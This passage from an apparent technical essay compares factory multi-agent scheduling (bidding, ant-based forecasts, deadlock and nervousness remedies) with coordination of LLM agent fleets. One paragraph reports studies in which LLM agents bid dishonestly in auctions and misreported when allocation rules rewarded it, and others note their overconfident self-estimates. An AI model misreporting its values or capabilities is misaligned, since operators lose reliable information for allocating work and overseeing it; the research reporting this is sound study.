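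The simulated plant was also a fairly easy case. When all the machines in a block are identical, choosing the one with the fewest workpieces is probably close to the best choice. Bussmann and Schild tried a harder case too, in which every workpiece was different and the operations were spread irregularly over the machines. They considered the performance satisfactory, but they couldn't calculate the optimum because the problem was too complex.

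In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed the system alongside an existing cylinder-head line in Stuttgart. In tests, the system's throughput was close to the simulated figure. The company then moved it to another site, added two machines and used it for five years, until that type of cylinder head went out of production. The company never built a second one, for economic reasons.

### What a bid leaves out

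Each bid in Production 2000+ contains two numbers, and the workpiece uses the number of operations only to break a tie. A workpiece that needs twenty minutes of machining counts the same as one that needs two minutes. The bids also don't show whether a machine is due for maintenance.

Monostori and colleagues report a more general criticism by Parunak, who had led the work on YAMS. A market reduces a complicated situation to a single number attached to one fixed choice, such as the price for doing a particular job. It can't take account of linked conditional commitments, for example that a furnace will be cheap to use on Thursday if two other batches arrive by then. According to Monostori and colleagues, markets have succeeded mostly in systems that return to the same state after every decision. A plant that makes thousands of similar cylinder heads probably comes fairly close to this, which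 may be one reason bidding worked so well there.

The contract net doesn't require such narrow bids. Smith warned that using a single numerical priority means assuming that all agents agree about what is important, and that importance has only one dimension. The contract net therefore allows bids to contain descriptions, like the lists of sensors in the traffic network, but somebody has to program a way of comparing them. Some later factory designs use a simpler method, in which machines bid prices and the manager chooses the lowest. But Bussmann points out that it isn't clear whether a system that maximizes this artificial profit also serves the company's real goals.

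Bidding also depends on honest bids. A machine that understated the size of its buffer would win more work. Bussmann and Schild included no safeguard against this, because a single authority had designed all the agents and gave them few interests of their own. Where bidders have their own interests, one standard safeguard is a Vickrey auction, in which the best bidder wins but the second-best bid sets the price. A bidder then gains nothing by misstating what the task is worth to it.

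### Can LLM agents make accurate bids?

An LLM agent fleet with one owner seems to meet Bussmann and Schild's condition, but an honest bid can still be wrong. A machine's agent bids by counting workpieces and looking up which operations the machine can do, but an LLM agent bidding to fix a bug has to predict whether it will succeed. *COALESCE* (2025) raises a similar concern about using the contract net with LLM agents, because their skills are hard to quantify and their results are uncertain.

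Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested this kind of prediction on 93 real software repairs. Before each repair, they asked six models to estimate their chance of success and the number of tokens they would use. The models' success rates were between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Their token estimates were even less accurate. For example, Gemini 3 Pro estimated about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

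Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated auctions in which a computed bid represented each model. The bid was the price at which the model would expect to break even, given its estimated chance of success *p*, its expected token cost *c* and a $2 penalty for failure:

bid = (*c* + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The model won if its bid was below a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. GPT-5.2's average estimate of 63% gives a bid of about $1.16 even before token costs, which is too high to win. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 93% gives a bid of about $0.15. As a result, Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both models had solved 81% of the tasks.

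Showing the models a summary of their past results made their estimates considerably more accurate but hardly improved the auctions. The models still earned $0.23 less per task than they would have with perfect predictions of which tasks they could solve, compared with $0.24 less before. The summary covered only how well a model did on average, but the auction also depends on predicting which particular tasks the model will fail.

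The direction of the error varies too. GPT-5.2 underestimated itself in this test, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about short coding tasks. In another experiment in the paper, models could accept or decline nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts and made more money, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the poor results came mainly from those estimates.

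Agents don't necessarily become less overconfident by doing the work. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer coding tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model estimated a 77% success rate for work it had already finished, when the true rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to produce the most accurate estimates.

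An auction can make overconfidence more harmful, because the agent that most overestimates itself is likely to win. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) had models bid on the steps of a problem, with each bid equal to the model's confidence minus a penalty for cost. When they used the models' stated confidence, the auction did worse than a single strong model on four of five benchmarks. When they adjusted the confidence levels using data on how often the models had been right on other tasks, the auction beat the single model on all five, though by only 0.2 percentage points on a test of scientific programming.

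LLM agents may also bid dishonestly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put two Llama models in an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. One bid its true value in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only one. Most of the dishonest bids were close to the true value, and the outcome was still efficient every time. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found more deliberate misreporting when the rules for allocating places rewarded it. Agents with the same owner may still misreport if the owner tells each one to maximize its own score.

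The type of bid used in Production 2000+ may therefore suit LLM agent fleets better than a bid based on confidence, because ordinary software can check it. A program can count each agent's unfinished tasks and check which tools it can use. The orchestrator can also keep its own record of which models succeed at which kinds of task. If all the workers are copies of one model, they differ in little else except what each has already read.

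Better allocation has a limited payoff. On 50 tasks that all six models attempted in Fradkin and Krishnan's study, the best single model solved 37. Choosing the right model for each task would have raised that to 42.

### Dining philosophers and shared files

LLM agents can also end up in a circular wait. Suppose one coding agent locks the database file and then needs the payments file, while another has locked the payments file and needs the database file. If neither gives up its lock, both wait forever.

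The classic example of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this task to groups of five LLM agents that all acted at the same time without communicating. Deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked 13% of the time, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

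These figures overstate how often the agents got stuck for good. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a deadlock as soon as all the forks were taken and nobody had two, even though an agent could still have put its fork down. They also counted runs in which the agents ran out of time.

They then tried several remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest rate:

| Change | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
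| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% |
| Instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| Rule for which fork to pick up first | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The underlying problem is that identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same choice, a particular concern for fleets made of copies of one model. Three rounds of messages gave the agents time to agree on different roles, but required four to five times as many model calls. The rule about forks, which told neighboring agents to start with opposite hands, added one paragraph to the prompt and led to more meals than the messages did.

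Having agents take turns does not always prevent deadlock. When only one agent acted at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs. Its agents often chose to wait, and many of those runs ran out of time.

Production 2000+'s enforcement award wouldn't work for locked files, because two agents can't both have exclusive use of the same file the way a conveyor can hold one workpiece too many. The idea of a direction without loops does work for files. If every file has a number and agents must lock files in ascending order, the agent that holds the highest-numbered locked file can only be waiting for a file with a higher number. Nobody has locked any of those, so this agent can always continue, and the agents can't end up waiting for each other in a circle.

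The software that manages the locks could enforce this rule by refusing requests made in the wrong order, which would be safer than relying on every agent to follow a prompt. It could also make locks expire unless agents renew them, like the reservations in later PROSA systems, so that a crashed agent doesn't block a file indefinitely. However, agents often discover partway through a task that they need another file, and if that file has a lower number than one they have already locked, they would have to release their locks and start again.

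### When the bottleneck is a human reviewer

Back-pressure could be useful when LLM agents produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose thirty coding agents each finish two changes a day, and one person can properly review ten changes a day. The backlog grows by fifty changes a day. After a five-day week there are 250 unreviewed changes, enough to keep the reviewer busy for another five weeks. Many may no longer fit the rest of the code by the time the reviewer gets to them.

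To apply the rule from Production 2000+, the fleet would count each agent's unfinished changes together with its finished changes that are still waiting for review. A limit of two per agent would cap the total at sixty. Once the fleet reaches that cap, an agent can start a new change only when the reviewer finishes reviewing an old one, so the fleet slows to ten changes a day. A new change then waits up to about six days. Reducing the limit to one would cut this to three days without reducing output, as long as the reviewer always has something to review.

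A limit on unfinished work alone wouldn't achieve this. An agent that has just submitted a change looks free, like machine C with its three stuck workpieces, so the orchestrator would give it another task.

Besides limits on individual agents, a fleet needs a limit on its total unreviewed work, however many agents it has. In a factory, a limit on each machine also limits the total, but an orchestrator whose workers are all full could start thirty more copies, each with an empty buffer. The orchestrator also needs the reason no agent is accepting a task, as in Smith's distinction between "busy" and "ineligible". More agents might help if none of the existing ones has the right tools, but not if they are all waiting for the reviewer.

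Rejected changes create the same kind of loop as repairs in a factory. Suppose the reviewer's queue is full of rejected changes that need to go back to the agents that wrote them, but those agents have no room because they hold finished changes waiting to enter the queue. An equivalent of the enforcement award would let an agent take back its rejected change even when it is over its limit, which would free a place in the queue without increasing the total number of changes.

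The requirement for a single point of entry matters here too. If human programmers also send changes straight to the reviewer, their changes can take the places that rejected ones leave, and the total can exceed the limit. The simplest solution would be to count the programmers' changes toward the same limit.

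## Local decisions that harm the whole, and forecasts that correct them

Limits on unfinished work keep a factory from jamming, but they don't make its agents choose well. Agents with a local view tend to pick the option that looks best for them, even when it harms the other agents more than it benefits the one choosing. Factory researchers call this myopia.

A local decision can harm the whole even with only two jobs and two machines. Job A takes four minutes on machine 1 or five minutes on machine 2. Job B takes four minutes and can use only machine 1. Job A's agent chooses first and takes machine 1 because it is faster, so job B has to wait.

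| A's choice | A finishes | B finishes | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Minute 4 | Minute 8 | 8 minutes |
| Machine 2 | Minute 5 | Minute 4 | 5 minutes |

The makespan is the time from the start of the first job in a batch to the end of the last. A's choice raises it from five minutes to eight, because A saves one minute and B loses four.

The result also depends on which agent chooses first. If B's agent has already booked machine 1, that machine can't finish A before minute 8, so A's agent, still seeking the earliest finish for its own job, picks machine 2 and the batch takes five minutes. An auction in which each job takes the earliest finish has the same weakness, because it evaluates only one job at a time.

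### Social and temporal myopia

In *The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems* (2013), Zambrano Rey, Pach and colleagues set out to study myopic behavior formally, which they said nobody had done for heterarchical control. They distinguish social from temporal myopia. An agent is socially myopic if it doesn't take account of other agents, either because it lacks information about them or because its decision rule is too simple to use that information. It is temporally myopic if it can't estimate the later consequences of what it does now.

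If B is already waiting when A chooses, A's mistake is purely social, because A could have asked what B needed. If B arrives a minute later, A also needs to predict B's arrival. The two dimensions overlap in practice, because an agent can hardly predict what will happen in a factory without knowing what the other agents intend to do.

Zambrano Rey and colleagues tested several mechanisms together. To reduce temporal myopia, each product's agent creates helpers that plan its whole sequence of operations instead of only the next one. A feedback loop adjusts when the product enters the factory, and the helpers plan from that time. To reduce social myopia, each product's agent calculates a "social factor" that makes it behave more altruistically or more competitively depending on its situation. An altruistic A could then leave machine 1 to B. The agents try out their plans in a simulation before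 following them.

In simulated factories, these mechanisms performed better than agents that only reacted to events. Zambrano Rey and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the longer planning horizon and the balance between local and global goals.

Myopia can also be useful, because an agent that considers very little can decide very quickly when a machine breaks down. In *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control*, a doctoral thesis on flexible manufacturing systems (FMS), Zambrano Rey (2014) therefore tries to correct only the most harmful short-sighted decisions.

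### A supervisor that simulates the agents below it

The thesis uses semi-heterarchical control, in which peers run the factory under a supervisor that can advise, constrain or override them. Zambrano Rey split the control of an assembly cell into four kinds of decision and gave the supervisor two of them:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| When each product enters the cell | Supervisor |
| Which machine does each operation | Supervisor |
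| Which route the product takes | The product's agent |
| Which waiting product a machine takes next | The machine's agent, in order of arrival |

The supervisor looks for a good plan by trial and error. A genetic algorithm proposes a machine for every operation by repeatedly combining and altering the better plans in a set of candidates. A feedback controller then adjusts the products' entry times. A simulation of the plan predicts when each product will finish, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving. The simulation includes the rules that products use to choose their routes, so the supervisor can account for those choices when it plans.

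The supervisor could use its results to dictate an agent's decision, give the agent a set of options, or adjust the settings of the agent's own rule, such as how much weight it gives to traffic. Zambrano Rey tested only the first method.

The tests used a cell at the University of Valenciennes in France, where robots assemble letters of the alphabet from small parts. Self-propelled shuttles carry the letters around a one-way conveyor. Most operations take 20 seconds, and at least two machines can do each of them. For comparison, Zambrano Rey simulated the cell without a supervisor under two local rules. The first sent each product to the machine that would be free soonest. Under the second, each machine broadcast a signal of how attractive it was, and products moved toward the strongest signal.

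The measure was the variance of the products' completion times, which is low when they finish close together. When the supervisor chose the machines for an order of identical letters, the variance fell by about 79% or more. With mixed orders and control over both machines and entry times, it fell by at least 65%. Controlling entry times alone helped less, and stopped helping when 28 products saturated a cell with three assembly machines.

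The practical improvement is smaller than these percentages suggest, because variance is a squared measure. A 79% reduction in variance means that the typical spread in finishing times fell by a little over half. A supervisor can also reduce variance by making early products finish later, so lower variance doesn't necessarily mean a shorter makespan.

One unsupervised run failed more obviously. With 28 products in the cell, every product looking for a machine chose the same one as soon as a space opened in that machine's queue. They crowded onto the same stretch of conveyor and the cell came to a standstill. Each product had followed a sensible rule, but the rule didn't account for the other products following it too. The supervisor's plan avoided this deadlock.

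Zambrano Rey then simulated a machine unexpectedly going out of service and compared two supervisors. One controlled both machine choice and entry times, while the other controlled only entry times and let the products choose machines. With four products, leaving the choice to the products increased deviations from due dates by about 20%. With 24 or 28 products, the increase was only 1%, because the cell was so full that few options remained.

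In an article with the same title as the thesis, Zambrano Rey, Bonte and colleagues (2014) conclude that such a supervisor can reduce myopia while the cell remains simple to control and able to react to disturbances. However, the breakdown test suggests that the supervisor is most useful when there is spare capacity to allocate.

The supervisor also depends on the accuracy of its simulation. On the real cell, deviations from due dates were 9% larger than the simulation predicted for four products and 13% larger for eight. When a machine went out of service for 40 to 60 seconds, these gaps grew to 17% and 20%, respectively. The simulation assumed fixed travel times and ignored communication delays, and these simplifications matter more when shuttles crowd around the remaining machines. Calculating a plan took only about one second for four products and six seconds for eight, but the time grows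 with order size.

### Ants that explore and reserve

Valckenaers and Van Brussel (2005) developed a remedy that doesn't need a supervisor with a model of the whole factory. They extended PROSA with coordination methods based on how ants look for food.

*Go to the Ant* (Parunak, 1997) describes how ants form paths to food. An ant wanders at random but tends to move toward any scent it detects. It leaves a scent only while it is carrying food, so scented paths lead to food. Other ants that follow the path find the food and strengthen the scent on their way back. Because the scent evaporates, the path disappears once the food runs out and ants stop renewing it, without any ant having to tell the others.

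In a factory, the ants are small programs that travel from one agent to the next over the computer network. A swarm of them makes up the delegate multi-agent system (D-MAS) that later PROSA systems use. Holvoet, Weyns and Valckenaers, in *Patterns of Delegate MAS*, describe three types of ant, which together work as follows:

1. **Signposting.** Each machine's agent regularly sends out feasibility ants, which leave signs around the factory that point the way to the machine.
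2. **Exploring.** An order's agent sends exploration ants to look for possible routes. At each machine, an ant asks when the part would be finished if it arrived at a certain time. It takes the answer to the next machine on the route, and so carries out the whole job virtually.
3. **Choosing.** The ants report their routes and finish times, and the order's agent picks one route as its intention.
4. **Reserving.** Intention ants follow the chosen route and book a slot at every machine.
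5. **Refreshing.** The order's agent keeps sending intention ants to confirm its bookings. Any booking that it stops confirming expires. It also keeps exploring in case a better route appears.

Suppose the workshop receives an order for twenty valve covers, which need milling and then drilling. An exploration ant finds that the second mill could start them at ten on Thursday and finish at noon. It then checks when the drill could take parts arriving at noon. The drill is busy with pump housings until two, so it could drill the covers between two and three. Another ant tries the other mill and finds a route that ends at four. The order's agent chooses the route that ends at three and books the second mill and the drill.

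These bookings also produce forecasts. The drill's agenda now shows that it will be busy until three, and the order's route shows when the covers are expected to be ready. Each machine's agent provides the information about its own machine, following the rule that every fact has one owner, so no central program needs a model of how all the machines work.

Holvoet and colleagues give several reasons for delegating this work to ants. If orders and machines negotiated directly, each agent would have to manage many conversations at once while other agents came and went, and its program would become very complicated. Holvoet and colleagues argue that hierarchies of supervisors, which could gather and filter the information, tend to fail in very large systems that change quickly. Agents that communicate only with their immediate neighbors avoid both problems but make considerably worse decisions.

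Monostori and colleagues call the expiry of old information "forget and refresh". If bookings last ten minutes and agents confirm them every three, a cancelled order frees all its slots within ten minutes. If a mill's agent crashes and loses its agenda, the next intention ants rebuild it within about three minutes. But two hundred orders with five bookings each would require a thousand confirmations every three minutes, even if nothing had changed. Longer-lasting bookings would need fewer messages, but abandoned ones would block machines for longer.

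### Forecasts for a 3D-printing company

Monostori and colleagues describe a prototype that brought these forecasts to a 3D printing company, whose machines use a laser to build products layer by layer from liquid plastic or metal powder. The company's in-house software for managing production couldn't make short-term forecasts, so the project team added a D-MAS to it.

The main difficulty was that each machine builds several products at once. Choosing which products to combine and how to fit them into the machine's workspace is called nesting. Build time depends mostly on the number of layers, so an order's finish time depends on which other products are in the same build. Proper nesting requires long calculations and often a person's help, so it is far too slow to repeat every time the ants refresh their information. The team therefore wrote quick models that approximate the result. The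 system treats a wrong approximation like any other disturbance.

The prototype generated forecasts with the company's software. This showed that a factory can add a D-MAS without replacing its existing system, and that the ants can work with approximate models of a complicated process. Monostori and colleagues suggest that customers could also benefit. For example, a surgeon waiting for a custom-made surgical guide could schedule the operation with less slack. They give no figures for the accuracy of the forecasts or for any improvement in production, so the prototype is evidence that the method is workable, but not that it benefits the factory.

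### How one agent's decision spoils another's forecast

A D-MAS forecast assumes that the other agents will do what they currently intend. If the printing company adds a tall implant to a build, the build needs more layers and every product in it finishes later. In the workshop, a rush order could push the valve covers back from two o'clock to four. Two orders might explore at the same moment and find the same free hour on the drill. The first to book it gets it, and the other has to look again.

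Better models of the machines wouldn't solve this problem. As Parunak points out, no single agent can predict the effect of its actions on a shared environment, because the effect also depends on what the others do. Holvoet and colleagues add that when one order moves to a different machine, it can change the options of other orders, which may then move too. They recommend some inertia in agents' behavior so that these chain reactions don't make the factory unstable.

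An accurate forecast doesn't make an agent less selfish either. In the example with two machines, A's exploration ants would correctly report that machine 1 finishes at minute 4 and machine 2 at minute 5. If B hadn't booked yet, A would still choose machine 1. D-MAS provides much of the information that myopic agents lack, but an agent that seeks only the earliest finish for its own order will use that information to get it. Correcting this selfishness requires something else, such as the social factor, a supervisor, or a scheduler whose advice the orders' agents prefer to follow.

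### A shared medium for LLM agents

An LLM agent fleet can have the same problem. Suppose a coding agent can run its tests in five minutes on an ordinary server or in four minutes on the only server with a graphics card. If it picks the faster server, it may delay another agent whose tests need the card.

LLM agents also have trouble handling large numbers of messages, which factory agents mostly don't. A machine's agent can process thousands of short numeric messages, but an LLM agent has to read text, where every token costs money and too much of it may make the agent lose track of what matters. Telling every agent everything about the others would reduce its ignorance but might make its decisions worse.

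Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, tested ScaleMAS, a system that limits how far this reading applies. Its agents share a store of messages, where they can publish a message, search for messages by content, or open particular messages by number. No agent has a special role, gives another agent work or messages another agent directly.

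Each message describes a piece of finished work, its result, how the agent reached it, and which earlier messages the agent relied on. A search returns at most eight messages, however many the store contains. On two of the four benchmarks, a message's description and result could total at most 256 tokens, so a search returned at most about 2,000 tokens of findings, plus short explanations and links.

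The order of the search results depends partly on how well a message matches the query and partly on its citation weight, *s*. A new message has a weight of zero. Each time a later message cites it, the weight moves 30% of the way toward one:

new weight = *s* + 0.3 × (1 − *s*)

One citation therefore gives a weight of 0.3, and a second one immediately afterwards raises it to 0.51. The weight shrinks by 2% at every step of the run, so it halves in about 34 steps if nobody cites the message again. Ants strengthen a scent trail in much the same way when they follow it, and the scent fades if they stop.

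In groups of eight agents, accuracy on a web research benchmark was 60.0% with the weight and 40.8% when the ranking used only the match with the query. Ranking by the match alone did no better than showing relevant messages in random order.

### Results with up to 128 agents

Qi and colleagues compared ScaleMAS with agents that worked independently and with three other ways of organizing a group. In Multi-Agent Debate, every agent reads every other agent's output. In DeLM, all agents read and write one shared text. In AOrchestra, an orchestrator gives tasks to worker agents, which report back to it.

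The benchmarks were web research, mathematical proofs in Lean, repairs to real software, and a new test called Contradiction Audit. To build the new test, Qi and colleagues inserted 20 contradictions into the documentation of each of 16 software projects. The agents had to find the contradictions among many unrelated passages.

With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the number of agents from one to sixteen raised ScaleMAS's score from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research and from 4.1% to 29.4% on Contradiction Audit. On software repairs, the benefit leveled off after eight agents. Using about 20 million tokens per research question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60%, while sixteen DeLM agents scored 26%. The advantage could be much smaller with a stronger model. With Claude-5-Sonnet, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8% on web research, compared with 73.0% for eight debating agents at a similar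 cost.

In larger tests with Qwen3.5-9B, the benefit of adding agents depended on the task. On Lean proofs, the score leveled off just below 60% after about sixteen agents. On Contradiction Audit, it improved with every doubling of the number of agents and reached 50.9% with 128, while Debate and DeLM never got above 7%. Extra agents can share the work of searching a large body of text for many separate errors, but they may not help with a proof that is too hard for the model.

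Except on Contradiction Audit, Qi and colleagues counted a task as solved if any agent in the group solved it. More agents would raise such a score even if they never communicated, and a company would still have to work out which agent was right. A test with four agents gives a better idea of what sharing contributed. Qi and colleagues compared the normal system with one in which each agent could read only its own messages, and with agents that had no store at all:

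| Benchmark | Shared store | Private stores | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Lean proofs | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Software repairs | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Contradiction Audit | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

On web research, about half of the improvement came from reading other agents' messages and the rest from keeping searchable notes, which would also help an agent working alone.

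The agents also seem to have saved each other work. On web research, agents in groups of eight averaged 205 turns before answering, compared with 304 for an agent working alone. In the groups of eight, 24% of correct answers relied on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened.

### Losing agents

When Qi and colleagues added an agent that failed at every step to seven healthy ScaleMAS agents, the group scored 19.4% on Contradiction Audit, the same as the seven alone. DeLM's score fell below 1% when one of its agents failed, possibly because the failure affected the step that divides up the task.

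In another test, each agent had a fixed chance of being absent at each step. When that chance was 80%, eight ScaleMAS agents solved 22% of the Lean problems, down from 49% when all were present, and a single agent solved 2%. AOrchestra lost more than half its score when the chance was only 20%, because everything had to pass through an orchestrator that was sometimes absent.

An agent that publishes convincing mistakes could do more harm than one that publishes nothing, because it could mislead the others, especially if they cite its work and push it up the search results. Qi and colleagues describe a run in which all four agents pursued the wrong actor until one checked an unverified clue. In another, an agent ruled out the correct poet and a second agent found the error. The researchers picked these runs to illustrate coordination, so the runs show that agents can correct each other but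 not how often they do.

### What ScaleMAS lacks

ScaleMAS and D-MAS both let agents coordinate by leaving information in a shared medium, without having to know or wait for one another. The main difference is that the information concerns the future in D-MAS and the past in ScaleMAS.

| | D-MAS | ScaleMAS |
|---|---|---|
| What agents leave for others | Signs and reservations | Reports of finished work |
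| What happens to old information | It expires unless agents renew it | It stays, but ranks lower in searches |
| Forecasts of load | Yes, from machines' agendas | None |

ScaleMAS requires every message to record work already done, so an agent can't reserve a task, and the others can't tell when it has started one. In one of the Lean runs, all eight agents began with the same approach and divided up the proof only after some of them had published partial results. The duplicated work wasted tokens but caused no other harm, because each agent had its own tools. Agents that edit the same files or share a test server would interfere with each other much more.

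The lack of expiry was also harmless in these tests because the documents the agents read didn't change. In a live software project, a message that the payments module reports prices in dollars would remain in the store after the module switched to cents. If many agents had cited the message, it might appear above the correction for a while.

A fleet could combine the two designs. Before changing the payments module, an agent would publish an intention that expires after twenty minutes unless the agent renews it. Other agents searching for the module would find the intention and could work on something else. An ordinary program could keep an agenda for the server with the graphics card and answer what-if queries, as the drill's agent does. Agents would then see how long they would have to wait, but an agent that doesn't need the card would still need a reason to leave it free.

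Such forecasts would be only as accurate as the estimates behind them. A mill's work is easy to predict because it takes about the same time for every housing, but LLM agents are poor at predicting their own work, as Fradkin and Krishnan found with token use. Forecasts for test servers and human reviewers would probably be more reliable, because a program can base them on past records. If agents have already reserved several days of a reviewer's time, the orchestrator can give the agents work that doesn't need that reviewer.

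## Instability when agents keep changing their plans

Holvoet and colleagues warned about chain reactions in which one order's change of plan prompts others to change theirs. These chain reactions may never stop, even if every agent follows a sensible rule.

Monostori and colleagues note that connecting stable systems can produce an unstable whole, a well-known result in control theory. Suppose the milling and drilling sections each adjust their daily output to the other's. Drilling changes its output by 12 parts for every 10-part change in milling, and milling matches any change in drilling. Each section is stable on its own, because it adjusts once and then stops if the other's output stays constant. When the two are connected, a change of 10 parts in milling leads to a change of 12 in drilling, then 12 in milling, then 14.4 in drilling, and so on. If drilling changed by only 8 parts for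 every 10, the changes would shrink each round and die out.

Small-gain theorems generalize this example. Roughly, they guarantee that two connected systems are stable if every disturbance comes back smaller after one trip around the loop. A pair that fails this test may still be stable.

Instability can be a regular oscillation or chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. Monostori and colleagues list chaotic behavior and myopia among the disadvantages of cooperative control.

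### Ten jobs and two machines

Suppose ten jobs are waiting at one mill and none at an identical second mill. All ten agents check the queues at the same moment, see lengths of 10 and 0, and move to the second mill. At the next check they see 0 and 10, so they all move back. They keep switching, and one mill is always idle.

The agents oscillate between queues because they act simultaneously on the same information. If the agents moved one at a time and saw up-to-date queues, five would move and the sixth would see two equal queues and stay. Delays make oscillation more likely because many agents can act before any of them sees what the others did.

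Letting each agent decide by coin toss whether to move also makes them less likely to all move together. If each of the ten agents moves with probability one half, the expected split is five and five. The split is exactly even only about a quarter of the time, but it is no worse than six and four about two-thirds of the time.

However, one half is the right probability only for the first move. If the agents in the longer queue keep tossing coins, they overshoot:

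| Queues now | Expected queues if each agent in the longer queue moves with probability 1/2 | Probability that would even them out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 1/2 |
| 7 and 3 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 2/7 |
| 6 and 4 | 3 and 7 | 1/6 |

An alternative is a threshold, such as moving only if the other queue is at least three jobs shorter. This prevents pointless moves between queues of six and four, but everyone would still move at once in the original example, where the gap is ten. A factory may therefore also need random draws to prevent these simultaneous moves.

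### Nervousness, from material planning to agents

Factory planners had a similar problem before they used agents. Material requirements planning (MRP) software works backward from a master schedule of finished products to calculate when to make or buy each component. Suppose a pump manufacturer has 40 castings in stock, needs all 40 this week, and buys them in batches of 50, with the next batch due next week. If a customer adds one pump to this week's schedule, the manufacturer is one casting short, and the software reschedules the whole batch for this week. The foundry then has to rearrange its own work.

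*A Nervousness Regulator Framework for Dynamic Hybrid Control Architectures* (Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues, 2016) traces the term "nervousness" to a 1975 article by Steele about this kind of software. The term originally meant that lower-level plans kept changing even though the master schedule hardly did. Later writers extended it to instability caused by disturbances inside or outside the factory. For systems of agents, the paper defines nervousness as erratic changes of decisions or intentions that leave the system no time to settle. One example is a product that keeps switching its choice of which machine to visit.

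Agents sometimes have good reason to change their plans. When a mill breaks down, for example, the jobs waiting for it should go elsewhere. The difficulty is getting agents to respond to such events but not to every small fluctuation, many of which are caused by other agents changing their plans.

### Thresholds, random draws and feedback

Jimenez and colleagues describe a remedy that the Leuven group behind PROSA proposed in 2005. An agent changes its intention only if the expected improvement is large enough, and a random draw decides whether it does so immediately. This suits forecasts made by ants because they take time to spread. While some agents wait, the forecasts begin to reflect the changes other agents have made, and the waiting agents may no longer need to change their own intentions.

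Using a coin toss to decide whether an agent changes its plan slows the response to real opportunities. A sensible exception would be a plan that has become impossible. If a mill is out of service for the day, keeping half its jobs waiting there does no good.

A fixed threshold can also be too strict on a quiet day and too loose on a chaotic one. In 2012, a team that included ADACOR's designer Leitão proposed adjusting the threshold with a PID controller, a standard engineering device. The controller would combine three quantities: how nervous the system is now (proportional), how much excess nervousness has built up (integral), and how fast nervousness is changing (derivative). For example, if agents normally change plans five times a minute and the rate jumps to twelve, the controller would make further changes harder until the rate drops.

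This adds another feedback loop, which can itself become unstable. A controller that reacts too strongly might freeze every agent's plan, release them all at once when nervousness disappears, and set off another wave of plan changes.

### Letting agents change their minds in a simulation

Duffie and Prabhu, who warned of chaos in *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems*, instead let agents revise their plans continuously in a fast simulation of the workstation. The real workstation follows only the best schedule found. Falú-Cruz (2014) describes this method, called arrival-time control, in *Control Theoretic Analysis of Highly Distributed Manufacturing Control Systems*, a thesis supervised by Duffie.

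Each order has a controller that decides when the order joins the workstation's queue. The controller uses this equation:

*a*(*t*) = *a*(0) + *k* ∫₀ᵗ (*d* − *c*(*τ*)) d*τ*

Here *a* is the order's arrival time, *d* is its due date, *c* is the simulation's predicted completion time, and *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. The integral adds up the past differences between *d* and *c*. The controller moves the arrival later if the order would finish early, and earlier if it would finish late.

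Suppose an order needs four hours of work and is due at hour 20. If it arrives at hour 10, the simulation predicts it will finish at hour 14, six hours early, so the controller moves the arrival toward hour 16. As long as the order doesn't have to queue, the deviation after time *t* is 6*e*^(−*kt*) hours, which shrinks to zero for any positive *k*.

That guarantee applies to continuous correction. If a program corrects the arrival time once per step, by *k* times the current deviation, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the deviation halves each time. With *k* = 2, it changes sign at every step but stays the same size, much like the ten jobs that move back and forth, and with *k* above 2 it grows.

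When orders compete for the same machine, an order waiting in the queue can't finish sooner by arriving slightly earlier, unless it overtakes another order. If there isn't enough capacity for all of them to finish on time, their arrival times converge and tiny differences determine which goes first, so the sequence may keep changing. In a real factory this would be nervousness, but in the simulation each new sequence is another schedule to evaluate. The system keeps the one with the smallest average deviation from the due dates.

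The method depends on a simulation that runs at least ten times faster than the factory. Falú-Cruz's analysis also assumes that due dates are known and constant, and that setup and transport take no time. Competition between orders seems to be common in practice. In production data for 221 orders at a company that forges car parts, many orders had the same due date, and the work waiting at one workstation sometimes exceeded 40 hours.

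### Testing a nervousness regulator

Jimenez and colleagues tested a regulator on a simulation of the assembly cell in Valenciennes that Zambrano Rey also used. A central scheduler set the order in which seven jobs entered the cell. One of two local rules then routed each job, which gave 128 possible combinations, or operating modes. The researchers simulated every mode and ranked them all by makespan.

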